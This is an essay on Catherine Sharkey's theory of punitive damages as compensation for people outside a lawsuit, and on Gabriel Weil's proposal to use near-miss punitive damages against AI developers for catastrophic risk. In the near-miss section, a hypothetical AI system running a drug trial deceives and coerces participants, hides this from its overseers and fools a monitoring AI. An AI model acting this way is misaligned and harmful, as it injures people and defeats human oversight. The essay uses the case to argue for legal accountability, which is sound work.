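# Catherine Sharkey's theory of punitive damages as societal damages, and its use for AI risk

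## Punitive damages and who receives them

In the United States, a court can order someone who has injured another person to pay punitive damages, which are money beyond the cost of the injury. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using them to charge developers of artificial intelligence for the risk of a catastrophe. His proposal raises the question of whether one injured person's lawsuit can make a developer pay for exposing everyone to a danger.

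In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2003) argued that large punitive awards often implicitly compensate people the defendant harmed who are not part of the lawsuit. Her theory addresses a puzzle in the ordinary rules of damages, so this section starts with those rules.

### Two kinds of damages

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who has been harmed (the plaintiff) sue the person or company that caused the harm (the defendant) for money. It includes cases about car crashes, defective products, fraud, libel and assault. Most of it is state law and varies from state to state. In an accident case, the plaintiff usually must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than it should have. For a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, courts apply strict liability, which means the defendant pays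 for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss, and can also receive punitive damages if the defendant behaved badly enough. Each state decides how bad the conduct must be. Arizona's courts have required malice, while a Utah statute allows punitive damages for "knowing and reckless indifference" to the rights of others. Such awards are uncommon. In a 1996 survey of large counties that Sharkey cites, judges and juries awarded punitive damages in 4.5 percent of the trials that plaintiffs won, though the share was 15.4 percent in fraud cases and 24 percent for intentional torts.

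Courts justify punitive damages, which exceed the plaintiff's loss, as punishment and as deterrence. Punishment is the older justification. Until the middle of the twentieth century, courts awarded them mostly for deliberate wrongs by one person against another, such as assault, libel or false imprisonment, so it was natural to base the sum on the wrong done to that one victim. Since the 1960s, juries have also awarded them against companies whose recklessness endangered large numbers of people. In these cases, the plaintiff's lawyer typically asks for a sum that matches the harm to the whole group, not just to the plaintiff.

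Deterrence aims to influence future conduct. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend a dollar on safety whenever that dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. Compensatory damages would be enough to create this incentive if every victim sued and won, but many never sue. The loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or the victim may be poor or ashamed of what happened. Sometimes nobody knows who caused the harm, as in Sharkey's example of a firm that dumps toxic waste at midnight. Some harm is also spread so thinly across society that no individual has much of a claim. In these cases the company pays for only a fraction of the harm, so it takes too little care.

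### The multiplier

In *Punitive Damages*, the law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (1998) proposed a rule to address this problem. Let *H* be the harm and *p* the chance that a court holds the injurer liable for it. If the court then orders total damages *D*, the injurer pays *p* × *D* on average, which equals the harm only if *D* = *H*/*p*. Compensatory damages cover *H*, so the punitive part is *H*/*p* − *H*, or *H*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

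Suppose an injury causes $100,000 of harm and the firm responsible has a one in four chance of being held liable. Total damages should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. On average, the firm pays for one in four such injuries, and that payment equals the harm from all four.

If *p* is 1, the punitive part is zero, so Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily allow punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They mention a separate case for punitive damages where someone profits from a malicious act. As *p* falls, the punitive part grows quickly, and at one chance in a hundred it is 99 times the harm. The formula leaves out the defendant's wealth and the wickedness of its conduct, although courts give weight to both. Someone also has to estimate *p*, and few juries will have evidence as good as what Polinsky and Shavell suggested gathering for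 midnight dumping. They proposed laying pressure-sensitive recorders across the road to count the night traffic, then using the count to estimate the odds that somebody would drive past and see the truck.

The payment deters the firm no matter who receives it, so the firm's incentives would be the same if the $300,000 went to the state treasury or was destroyed. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, wrote in 1972 that from an economic standpoint the payment of damages to the plaintiff was "a detail". By tradition, though, the plaintiff keeps the whole award. The person in the example who lost $100,000 receives $400,000, a windfall of $300,000. If *p* was one in four because three other victims never sued, the windfall corresponds to their losses, but they receive none of it.

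Economists came to see problems with the windfall. It attracts weak lawsuits, and people who stand to collect several times their loss have less reason to avoid being hurt. Polinsky and the economist Yeon-Koo Che therefore proposed in 1991 to "decouple" the defendant's payment from the plaintiff's recovery. Raising the payment makes the defendant more careful, which can offset the loss of care that results when a lower recovery leads to fewer suits. If the two amounts are set correctly, the level of care stays the same and society spends less on litigation. The difference between the amounts must still go to someone, and some states have split-recovery statutes, which send part of a punitive award to the state or to a fund.

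### State Farm v. Campbell

The U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) arose from a 1981 accident in Utah. Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a highway, and an oncoming driver, Todd Ospital, swerved to avoid him. The resulting collision killed Ospital and permanently disabled another driver, Robert Slusher. Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for $50,000, the limit of Campbell's insurance policy. His insurer, State Farm, refused against the advice of one of its own investigators and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. After a jury set damages at $185,849, State Farm's lawyer told the couple that they might want to put up for-sale signs. State Farm eventually paid the full sum, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

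The Campbells' lawyers presented the refusal to settle as one instance of a national scheme to hold down payouts. During a two-month trial with more than forty witnesses, the jury heard evidence of State Farm's business practices over twenty years in numerous states. Most of those practices had nothing to do with the Campbells' kind of claim. In his opening statement, their lawyer said he hoped the jurors would make the company "stand accountable for what it's doing across the country". The jury awarded the Campbells $2.6 million for their losses and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these sums to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million. The court relied partly on testimony that State Farm acted so secretively that it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases.

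That is a multiplier argument, and the formula would have supported far more than the jury awarded. With *H* at $1 million and *p* at 1/50,000, total damages come to $50 billion. That total is right only if each unpunished case did as much harm as the Campbells', which is surely not so (the Utah courts thought the individual harms were minor and the aggregate massive), but it illustrates how sensitive the rule is to a guess about *p*.

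The policyholders in other states whose treatment the jury had heard about would have received none of the money. The Campbells would not have kept much of it either. In 1984 Slusher and Ospital's estate had agreed not to collect from the Campbells in return for 90 percent of any verdict against State Farm. So about $130 million of the punitive award would have gone to the victims of a car crash, although it was meant to punish State Farm for mistreating insurance customers across the country. Sharkey remarks that the justices completely neglected this aspect of the case.

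The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the award violated the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which it reads as barring grossly excessive or arbitrary punishment. Its first concern was proportion, which judges assess under the test from *BMW v. Gore* (1996) by considering how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for comparable conduct. The ratio here was 145 to 1, and the most comparable civil penalty in Utah was a $10,000 fine. The Court set no maximum ratio, but wrote that few awards well above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It added that the limit may be one to one when compensatory damages are already substantial, as they were here at $1 million for eighteen months of distress.

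They also objected to basing punishment on conduct outside Utah. A state may not punish conduct that was lawful where it happened and, as a general rule, has no legitimate interest in punishing even unlawful acts beyond its borders. Another concern was repeated punishment. A verdict for the Campbells does not bind other policyholders, who could sue over the same practices and win punitive damages again, so a court may not decide "other parties' hypothetical claims" when it sets one plaintiff's award.

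The Court dealt briefly with the one-in-50,000 argument, saying it had "little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". Taken at face value, this rules out using the multiplier to justify a very large award, although Sharkey points out that in the same opinion the Court repeated with approval an earlier remark that a higher ratio might be necessary where an injury is hard to detect. She also noticed that the majority had faulted the Campbells for failing to show harm to the people of Utah, and inferred that a jury might still make a defendant pay for widespread harm if the harm stayed within one state. That reading was reasonable in 2003, but the next case ruled it out for damages meant to punish.

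### Philip Morris v. Williams

The U.S. Supreme Court faced the question of absent victims more directly in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), because the people outside the lawsuit were other smokers in Oregon. Jesse Williams had died from smoking Marlboros. His widow sued the manufacturer, Philip Morris, and a jury found that it had knowingly led him to believe that smoking was safe. For the deceit, the jury awarded $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in the state over forty years. Philip Morris had asked the judge to tell the jurors not to punish it for harm to people who might bring their own lawsuits, but the judge refused.

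The Court held, five to four, that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. It reasoned that a defendant has no chance to show, for example, that some other smoker knew cigarettes were dangerous or never believed the company. The jury would also have to guess how many such victims there were and how badly each was hurt. In earlier cases, judges had compared punitive awards with the harm the conduct could have caused, and plaintiffs had relied on that comparison. The majority said that it includes only potential harm to the plaintiff.

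Jurors may still consider injuries to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, since endangering many people is likely worse than endangering a few. If they might confuse this with punishing the defendant for those injuries, the trial court must, on request, guard against the confusion. Justice Stevens, dissenting, wrote that the "nuance eludes me". He thought that a jury that raises an award because the defendant hurt other people is punishing it for hurting them, and rightly so, just as a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier sentence. It would be hard to tell from a verdict which of the two the jurors had done. The rule matters more for lawyers, who can no longer ask jurors to count the state's dead smokers and set the punishment accordingly.

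Such invitations had been common. In *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, the law professor Thomas Colby (2008) describes a California jury that in 2002 gave one smoker with lung cancer $850,000 in compensatory damages and $28 billion in punitive damages, a sum that makes sense only as punishment for what happened to millions of others. He calls the holding in *Williams* revolutionary. The Court's limits on punitive awards were still in force when McMichael (2022) examined 167 awards of more than $100 million to find out whether the limits had made such awards predictable.

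Scholars disagree about how much room the Court's decisions leave to the states. Sharkey (2013) wrote in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Court had "all but rejected" economic deterrence in favor of retribution, but that state legislatures and courts keep some freedom to set the goals of their own damages law. Colby sees more room for the states. He reads *Williams* as forbidding only punishment for wrongs to the public, so a state could create a separate, nonpunitive kind of damages that makes the defendant bear the full cost of its conduct. The majority opinion did not address that possibility. Stevens touched on a version of it in his dissent, writing that awarding compensatory damages for harm to third parties "might well" violate due process, which makes it harder to defend large awards as compensation.

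## Sharkey's case for compensating people outside the lawsuit

A punitive award far larger than the plaintiff's loss is easier to explain if part of it represents other people's losses. Sharkey argued in 2003 that juries already award money on this basis, "however crudely". They hear that a company mistreated thousands of people and choose a sum that reflects the wider harm, but the others receive nothing. She proposed calling that part of the award societal damages. A jury or legislature would measure it openly, and the money would go to the people harmed or to a fund on their behalf.

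The figures in *BMW v. Gore* fit her reading well. BMW had sold Dr. Gore a repainted car as new, which lowered its resale value by about $4,000. It had sold 983 such cars across the country, 14 of them in Alabama, where he sued. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, or roughly $4,000 per repainted car, as expected given that Gore had asked for a penalty based on about a thousand cars. The later reduction is more suggestive. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not punish lawful sales in other states, the Alabama Supreme Court reduced the award to $50,000 without explaining the figure, which is close to the $56,000 total for 14 cars at $4,000 each.

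Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, described such awards as compensation before Sharkey did. In 2000 he wrote of "socially compensatory damages", which make society whole in the way that ordinary damages make one victim whole. He suggested that jurors estimate the chance that the defendant would otherwise escape full liability, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier. Sharkey mainly added the question of who should receive the money. Polinsky and Shavell had left victims' compensation out of their definition of social welfare.

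Sharkey still left room for punishment. She called the part of a punitive award that remains after removing societal damages "anti-social penalties", and meant it for deliberate wrongs such as a malicious attack on one person. She thought these penalties might also apply to "unrealized" torts, in which someone seriously endangers the public but the harm has not happened. This fits her scheme, since there is not yet a loss to compensate. But she discussed such penalties only in passing, saying that they resemble criminal fines and raise separate questions about whether courts or legislatures should set them.

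### Specific harms

Sharkey arranged harms to outsiders along a continuum. At one end are specific harms, where a court can identify the other people affected. She called those who have their own valid legal claims "absent plaintiffs". Her main example is *Ciraolo v. City of New York*, where Calabresi wrote his opinion.

City jail staff subjected Debra Ciraolo to a strip and body cavity search after she was arrested for a misdemeanor. City policy required this search for every arrestee, even when no one suspected a hidden object, and the policy plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. The jury awarded her $19,645 for her own loss and $5 million in punitive damages. According to the city's records, staff had searched about 65,000 people under the policy.

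If each of the 65,000 people searched suffered as much as Ciraolo, and the city had a one in 65,000 chance of being held liable, total damages should be 65,000 × $19,645, or about $1.28 billion. Traditionally, Ciraolo would collect all of it. Under Sharkey's proposal, each person searched could claim $19,645. The jury's $5 million award, divided equally among them, would have come to about $77 each.

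None of this money was paid as punitive damages, because the appeals court held that cities are immune from them. A class action soon followed, and a newspaper headline that Sharkey cites reported a $50 million settlement for 50,000 illegal searches, an average of $1,000 each. Sharkey conceded that a first victory can greatly increase other victims' incentive to sue, in which case one in 65,000 badly understates the odds of liability. She replied that the policy had been clearly illegal all along, and that people humiliated by officials often stay silent even when they have a good claim. Because settlements are negotiated, this one may fall well short of the harm. Still, the gap between $50 million and $1.28 billion illustrates how much the larger figure depends on assuming that every victim lost as much as the one who went to trial.

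Sharkey was more tentative about "quasi-plaintiffs", people the defendant harmed less severely who have no legal claim. In one case, Mary Howard, an assistant manager at a Nebraska truck stop, won $1,000 in compensatory damages and $2,000 in punitive damages for sexual harassment by a coworker. The jury also heard that he had directed lewd gestures and offensive jokes at four other women. Sharkey suggested that jurors could put a dollar value on the harm to each of these women and that a fund could pay them, even if none could have won a lawsuit.

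The obvious objection is that the law deliberately leaves many injuries without a remedy. Sharkey compared her proposal to an injunction, a court order to stop some conduct, which one plaintiff can win and which protects everyone in the same position. The comparison is imperfect because an injunction against harassment costs the employer little more when it protects five women instead of one, whereas damages rise with each person paid. Sharkey also acknowledged that some of the other women may not have considered themselves injured.

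### Diffuse harms

Diffuse harms, at the far end of the continuum, fall on society in general or on people who can't be identified individually. Sharkey compared damages for the most diffuse harms to taxes on alcohol and to effluent taxes, which are charges on pollution. A factory that pays for each ton it releases has a reason to release less, and no court has to work out which neighbors the pollution made ill.

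Smoking's harm to public health is another example. In 1998, forty-six states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with four tobacco companies. Sharkey saw the settlement as an attempt to make manufacturers relieve the harm they had caused, to the extent that states spent the payments on measures such as cancer scans for smokers. But reports from 2001 found that only about 5 to 7 percent of the money was going to tobacco programs, while states spent some of it on highways, sidewalk repairs and the legal fees of police officers accused of brutality. Earmarking the money would not fully solve this problem, because a legislature can cut the health budget by the amount the settlement brings in.

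Sharkey discussed concealed wrongs alongside diffuse harms, although they pose a different difficulty. Victims of a concealed wrong may know that they lost money but be unable to find out who caused the loss. For example, she supposed that State Farm had hidden its practices so well that its policyholders could not trace their losses to it. State Farm did in fact have a policy of keeping no corporate records about lawsuits against it.

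In both situations, a jury cannot add up individual losses, so Sharkey would have a legislature gather what evidence it can and set a multiplier for a whole type of case. Her example is five times compensatory damages for bad-faith insurance fraud. The plaintiff would receive the usual compensation, and the additional damages would go to a proxy fund, such as a program that helps people obtain insurance. The fund could help anyone in a group that this kind of fraud tends to hurt, even people the insurer did not cheat.

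Fixed multipliers have precedent. Federal antitrust law triples damages, and in *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler* (2003), a case about fraud against the government, the U.S. Supreme Court said treble damages have "a compensatory side". Sharkey distinguished a "remedial" multiplier, which pays to relieve the harm, from a "penal" one, which raises the penalty and enriches the plaintiff. The defendant may owe the same amount under either, so the distinction depends on how the money is used.

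A fixed multiplier spares jurors from guessing how many victims went uncounted, but an insurer that cheated two customers would pay the same multiple as one that cheated two million. If many victims of one scheme sue, each case also brings another multiplied award. Sharkey recognized that this could be a serious problem. She suggested that it might be a reason to resolve all punitive claims against a defendant in a single class action, a lawsuit in which one or a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Judge Jack Weinstein had certified such a class against tobacco companies in 2002. He was willing to consider spending part of an award on research and treatment grants to help people outside the class, including those exposed to secondhand smoke. An appeal was pending when Sharkey wrote.

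### Getting the money to the victims

Sharkey thought that split-recovery statutes supplied much of the machinery. In 2003 she counted eight:

| State | Share of the punitive award | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 50% | General fund |
| Georgia | 75%, in product liability cases only | State treasury |
| Illinois | Trial judge decides | Department of Human Services |
| Indiana | 75% | Violent Crimes Compensation Fund |
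| Iowa | 75%, unless the conduct was aimed at the plaintiff | Civil Reparations Trust Fund |
| Missouri | 50% | Tort Victims' Compensation Fund |
| Oregon | 60% | Criminal Injuries Compensation Account |
| Utah | 50% of the amount above $20,000 | General fund |

The states differ on whether lawyers' fees come out before the state takes its share. Four other states no longer had such laws. Kansas and New York had let theirs expire, Florida had repealed its statute, and Colorado's supreme court had struck down that state's law as a taking of the plaintiff's property.

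Legislatures passed these laws to discourage punitive claims, to end windfalls and sometimes to raise revenue. None designed its law to compensate the defendant's other victims. Some funds received very little. Illinois's department, for example, had collected only two payments since 1987, one of $2,000 and one of $23,000.

Iowa's statute comes closest to what Sharkey wanted because it makes jurors consider whether there were other victims. They must say whether the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff. If so, the plaintiff keeps the whole punitive award. If not, the plaintiff receives at most a quarter, and the rest goes to a fund for poor people's civil lawsuits and insurance assistance. Under the Iowa courts' interpretation, the answer depends on whether there is a class of potential victims.

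In *Wilson v. IBP* (1996), a nurse at IBP, a meatpacking company, had implied to a doctor that an injured worker, Kevin Wilson, was faking. Evidence at trial showed that she had said similar things about other workers, and that IBP rewarded divisions with low injury figures. Three days after Wilson ruptured a spinal disc, the company had encouraged him to come in and punch his time card. It told another worker to report to work the day after a finger amputation. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensatory damages and $15 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $100,000, but the Iowa Supreme Court set it at $2 million. Wilson received $500,000, and the other $1.5 million, less lawyers' fees, went to the state fund.

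Wilson's coworkers got no direct payment. Under Sharkey's approach, the jury would have valued their losses, and they could have claimed compensation from a fund created for them. If nobody could identify them, the money could have paid for training or some other improvement at the workplace. Iowa's system also had a more basic problem, which was that the state fund's administrators sometimes learned from newspapers or television that it was entitled to an award.

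Ohio's supreme court divided a punitive award without a statute authorizing it. In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (2002), a jury had awarded $49 million in punitive damages against an insurer for refusing in bad faith to cover a woman's cancer treatment. The court reduced this to $30 million on condition that her widower accept $10 million of it. The rest, after lawyers' fees, would go to a cancer research fund at Ohio State University, a choice that looked worse because the opinion's author had graduated from there. Sharkey sympathized with the aim but thought the court may have exceeded its authority. Cancer research does not compensate other patients whom the insurer denied treatment, and judges who raise money for a good cause come close to levying a tax. She would let courts order payments for specific harms but generally leave diffuse harms to legislatures.

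In *State Farm*, after Utah's supreme court restored the $145 million award, Utah's attorney general claimed half of it for the state under the split-recovery statute. The insurer's lawyer seemed unaware of the statute when he described to the U.S. Supreme Court how the money would be divided. Utah's half would have gone into general revenue, reducing the windfall without compensating any policyholder.

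For specific harms, Sharkey proposed an "ex post" class action, held after the first verdict. A jury would first decide the individual plaintiff's case. If the plaintiff won, the same jurors would decide whether the defendant had been reckless and, if so, hear evidence about others it had harmed in the same way. The usual class-action rules would then apply. The others could claim from the resulting fund or opt out and bring their own lawsuits. If someone opted out, their share would either count toward any later award or go back to the defendant. The plaintiff's lawyers would receive a percentage of what the others recovered, because they would otherwise have little reason to gather evidence about people who weren't their clients.

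Jurors would also have to know where the money was going. Split-recovery states usually keep this from them, partly for fear that jurors would inflate awards to support a public cause. The little evidence that Sharkey found does not support this fear. In an experiment by Anderson and MacCoun (1999), mock jurors were less likely to award punitive damages when the money went to a state or special fund than when it went to the plaintiff. When they did award damages, the amounts did not differ noticeably.

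Her later work kept the idea but shifted its emphasis. *The Future of Classwide Punitive Damages*, another 2013 article, argued for deciding punitive damages for a whole class together. According to its abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Sharkey Paper on Classwide Punitive Damages*, courts tend to refuse such classes when they view punitive damages as a matter between defendant and plaintiff, and are more willing to allow them when they see the damages as serving society. In *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (2021), Sharkey made "societal deterrence" central and proposed funds to address the windfall it creates. Legislatures, courts or the parties to a settlement could set up these funds, and she considered consumer protection an especially promising area. The shift to deterrence makes the theory easier to apply where victims are hard to find, but it weakens the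 link between the size of the payment and anyone's loss.

### Class actions and overdeterrence

Sharkey expected critics to say that her proposal gets around the safeguards of class actions. Before allowing a class action for damages, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common to be tried together. Courts often refuse to allow class actions in mass injury cases because causation or damages differ from victim to victim. A single plaintiff's lawsuit that ends in damages for thousands of people avoids that test.

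Sharkey replied that existing split-recovery laws are worse in this respect, since the state is "in effect 'bribed'" to overlook the missing protections. That may be true, but it doesn't defend her own proposal. Her better answer is the class action after the verdict, which restores most of the safeguards. But relying on a class action also limits her theory, because victims whose cases differ too much for one before trial will usually differ too much afterward. Sharkey admitted that mass injury cases remain difficult. Her method works best where one policy affected a known list of people in much the same way, as with the strip searches and the repainted cars.

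One unfairness to the defendant would remain, because other victims could wait to see whether the first plaintiff won before deciding whether to be bound by the result. Sharkey pointed out that later plaintiffs can already sometimes use an earlier verdict against a defendant, who cannot use a victory against people who were not in the first case.

Another danger is overdeterrence, where a company pays more than the harm it caused and so gives up worthwhile activity or spends too much on precautions. Sharkey discussed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Compensatory damages stood at $507.5 million when she wrote, and a jury had added $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon had also faced more than $5 billion in possible government penalties, but settled for a $25 million criminal fine and $100 million in restitution. If a jury ignores such payments when it sets societal damages, the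 company may pay for the same harm twice. The law professor Richard Epstein argued that accidents also produce gains that no court subtracts, as when a junior employee gets a chance to shine because the boss can no longer work. Sharkey accepted that supporters of societal damages might have to show, for each type of tort, why too little deterrence is the greater concern.

### Colby's objection and the *Williams* decision

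Colby raised a more fundamental objection to using punitive damages on society's behalf. Criminal defendants are entitled to proof beyond a reasonable doubt and to protection against being tried twice for the same offense, but defendants facing punitive damages are not. Colby thinks the lack of these protections is constitutional only because punitive damages historically punished a private wrong to the plaintiff, as a legalized form of revenge. On this view, a jury that punishes a company for harming the public is imposing punishment that belongs to criminal law, without the protections criminal law requires.

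Sharkey answers that compensation is not punishment. Jurors who assess societal damages put a value on losses, just as they do for the plaintiff, and the money goes to the people who suffered those losses. Colby's position is compatible with this, since he objects only to punishment.

It is still hard to decide when a payment is nonpunitive. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), a case about property forfeited to the government, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a payment as punishment unless its purpose was solely remedial. Sharkey wanted societal damages to deter as well as compensate. Deterrence alone should not make them punitive, because ordinary compensatory damages deter too. Her requirement of recklessness is harder to explain, since a careless company causes losses that are just as real. The requirement makes societal damages look more like the punitive damages they are supposed to replace.

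*Williams* prohibits punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, so its literal holding does not cover damages that truly compensate those people. In her 2013 abstract, Sharkey argued that states could probably define a societal purpose for punitive damages without violating the decision, because the Court had reaffirmed the states' primary role in choosing what punitive damages are for. But the Court's concerns about untested claims and guesswork still apply when the award is called compensation.

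Under this reasoning, the case for compensating absent plaintiffs is strongest if they join a class action after the verdict, because the defendant can then contest their claims. Quasi-plaintiffs have the weakest case, since the defendant could argue that they have no claim at all. For diffuse harms, a multiplier set by statute avoids asking jurors to guess about harm to strangers, but it gives the defendant no chance to show that it harmed fewer people than the legislature assumed. The case for calling the extra damages compensation is strongest if the statute bases the multiplier on evidence of uncompensated harm and restricts the fund to relieving that harm. It is much weaker if the money goes into general revenue, as in Utah.

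## Weil's case for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

Sharkey's societal damages cover losses that people outside the lawsuit have already suffered, whereas Gabriel Weil's proposal deals with losses that have not happened and that no court could make anyone pay for if they did. Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this kind, including human extinction, so the threat of ordinary damages does too little to make developers careful.

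Weil gave a numerical example of the conflict of interest in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. In his example, a company has an even chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's owners would die too, but they bear only a tiny share of the total loss, so the gamble is good for them even though it is bad for the world.

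Damages normally correct this imbalance, but only up to the amount a court can collect. Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, although his paper set the limit of insurability at $1 trillion. As he wrote in the magazine Noema, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. After a still larger disaster, there may be no courts, or nobody left to sue. Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks.

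### Near-miss cases

Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, when one of its systems causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests a catastrophe could easily have happened. In these near-miss cases, the developer can still pay and the courts still work. The jury would compensate the people who were hurt, then add punitive damages to match the expected cost of the catastrophe the developer risked.

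Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, it doesn't report the problem. It deceives and coerces people into joining, hides this from the humans in charge, and fools a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The people who deployed the system were lucky to discover the problem this way, perhaps because its goals were narrow or its planning short-term, but they could not have been confident of that beforehand.

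Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times the compensation, higher than the 145-to-1 ratio that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *State Farm*.

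### The formula

The money divides equally in this example because everyone suffered the same injury. For the general case, Weil gave a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

- *S* is the amount of punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, meaning the probability of each catastrophe times its cost, added together.
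- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the same conduct that is small enough for the defendant to pay for.
- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how much the uninsurable risk falls, in proportion, when the developer takes precautions against that injury.
- *EA* is the average of this elasticity across all the harms in *CT*.

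If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

For example, two plaintiffs might suffer equal losses from the same system. The system deceived one of them, an injury with an elasticity of 1. It hurt the other by misreading a label, an injury with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived plaintiff receives five-sixths of *N* and the other receives one-sixth. The shares add up to *N* as long as the average is weighted by the size of each loss.

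Weil weights the awards this way because punitive damages give a developer an extra reason to prevent whatever kind of injury leads to them. If misread labels led to the same punitive damages as deception, a developer might spend its safety budget on labels and leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged. Holding the total at *N* also helps, because if a developer prevents some compensable injuries without reducing *N*, the remaining plaintiffs receive larger shares. But if the developer prevents all compensable injuries, nobody can sue, and it pays nothing for the remaining risk of catastrophe.

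### A one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Weil's most extreme example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Its developer would owe a millionth of the value of what humanity stood to lose. Weil doesn't put a price on extinction, but when Filan mentioned that U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million, Weil called that figure the right order of magnitude. Tort awards for a death tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what the person's life was worth to that person, a rule Weil wants to change.

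Valued at $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. This leaves out future generations, whom Weil would also count. If the 100 trial participants were the only plaintiffs, each would receive $800 million in punitive damages, or 8,000 times their own loss.

If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $8 trillion, which would be as hard to collect as damages for an actual catastrophe. Weil acknowledged to Filan that an award would be too big to collect if the risk were as high as 50 percent, but this would also be true at far lower risks.

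Another difficulty is that a near miss may never happen. If the system had a 10% chance of causing one, an $80 billion award would cost the developer only $8 billion on average. The award would have to be $800 billion for expected payments to match expected harm. This is Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier again, with the chance of a near miss in place of the chance of being held liable. Weil's definition of *CT* as expected harm would produce the larger award. But he also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system actually did, which would leave out this adjustment.

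The hardest quantity to estimate is *N*. Weil suggests estimating it with model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could follow it, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying these chances by the size of the harm, then adding the results for all the routes, gives a minimum for *N*, since the testers may have missed some routes.

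Weil thinks jurors should judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of training or deployment, and should not raise their estimate just because something went wrong. Yet he thinks they are better placed than regulators because they know how the system failed. He told Filan that jurors can learn from the failure what the developer should have known, as long as they don't read too much into it. Jurors will find that hard with the plaintiffs in the courtroom.

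### Changes to the law

Weil wants strict liability because negligence usually requires a plaintiff to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. When nobody knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe, there may be no such precaution. Courts could solve this by classifying the training and deployment of certain systems as abnormally dangerous, as they do with blasting. He considers this a modest request but doubts courts will grant it unless someone persuades them the danger is real.

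Ramakrishnan (2026) thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* notes that courts have accepted that selling a drug at all can be negligent if it is too harmful for anyone to use, and they could treat releasing a dangerous model the same way. In his view, a developer that argued in its defense that it had no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. If so, existing law could already allow punitive damages in some of the worst near-miss cases.

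Weil's proposal also needs courts to award punitive damages without requiring malice or recklessness, which he calls a much heavier lift. State courts can drop the requirement, and he thinks lawyers should ask them to. But he doesn't expect the courts to agree, noting that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell either. A state legislature could make the change by statute.

Legislatures can't remove the constitutional limits on the size of awards, but Weil suggests that a statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy much of the U.S. Supreme Court's concern with fair notice. It would do less to address the Court's objections to disproportionate awards and to punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case.

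Other parts of his plan require legislation. Lawmakers could announce the rules before the first case arises, since developers will be more careful only if they expect to be liable. They could also send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund and require developers to carry liability insurance.

Insurance has become more prominent in Weil's recent work. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a February talk in which he combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that scale with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under the system Weil (2026) describes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the government would set a minimum level of coverage and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge the risk, with their own money at stake, and charge more when a system was hard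 to evaluate. Even developers who don't believe in the danger would have to convince a more cautious insurer before they could proceed.

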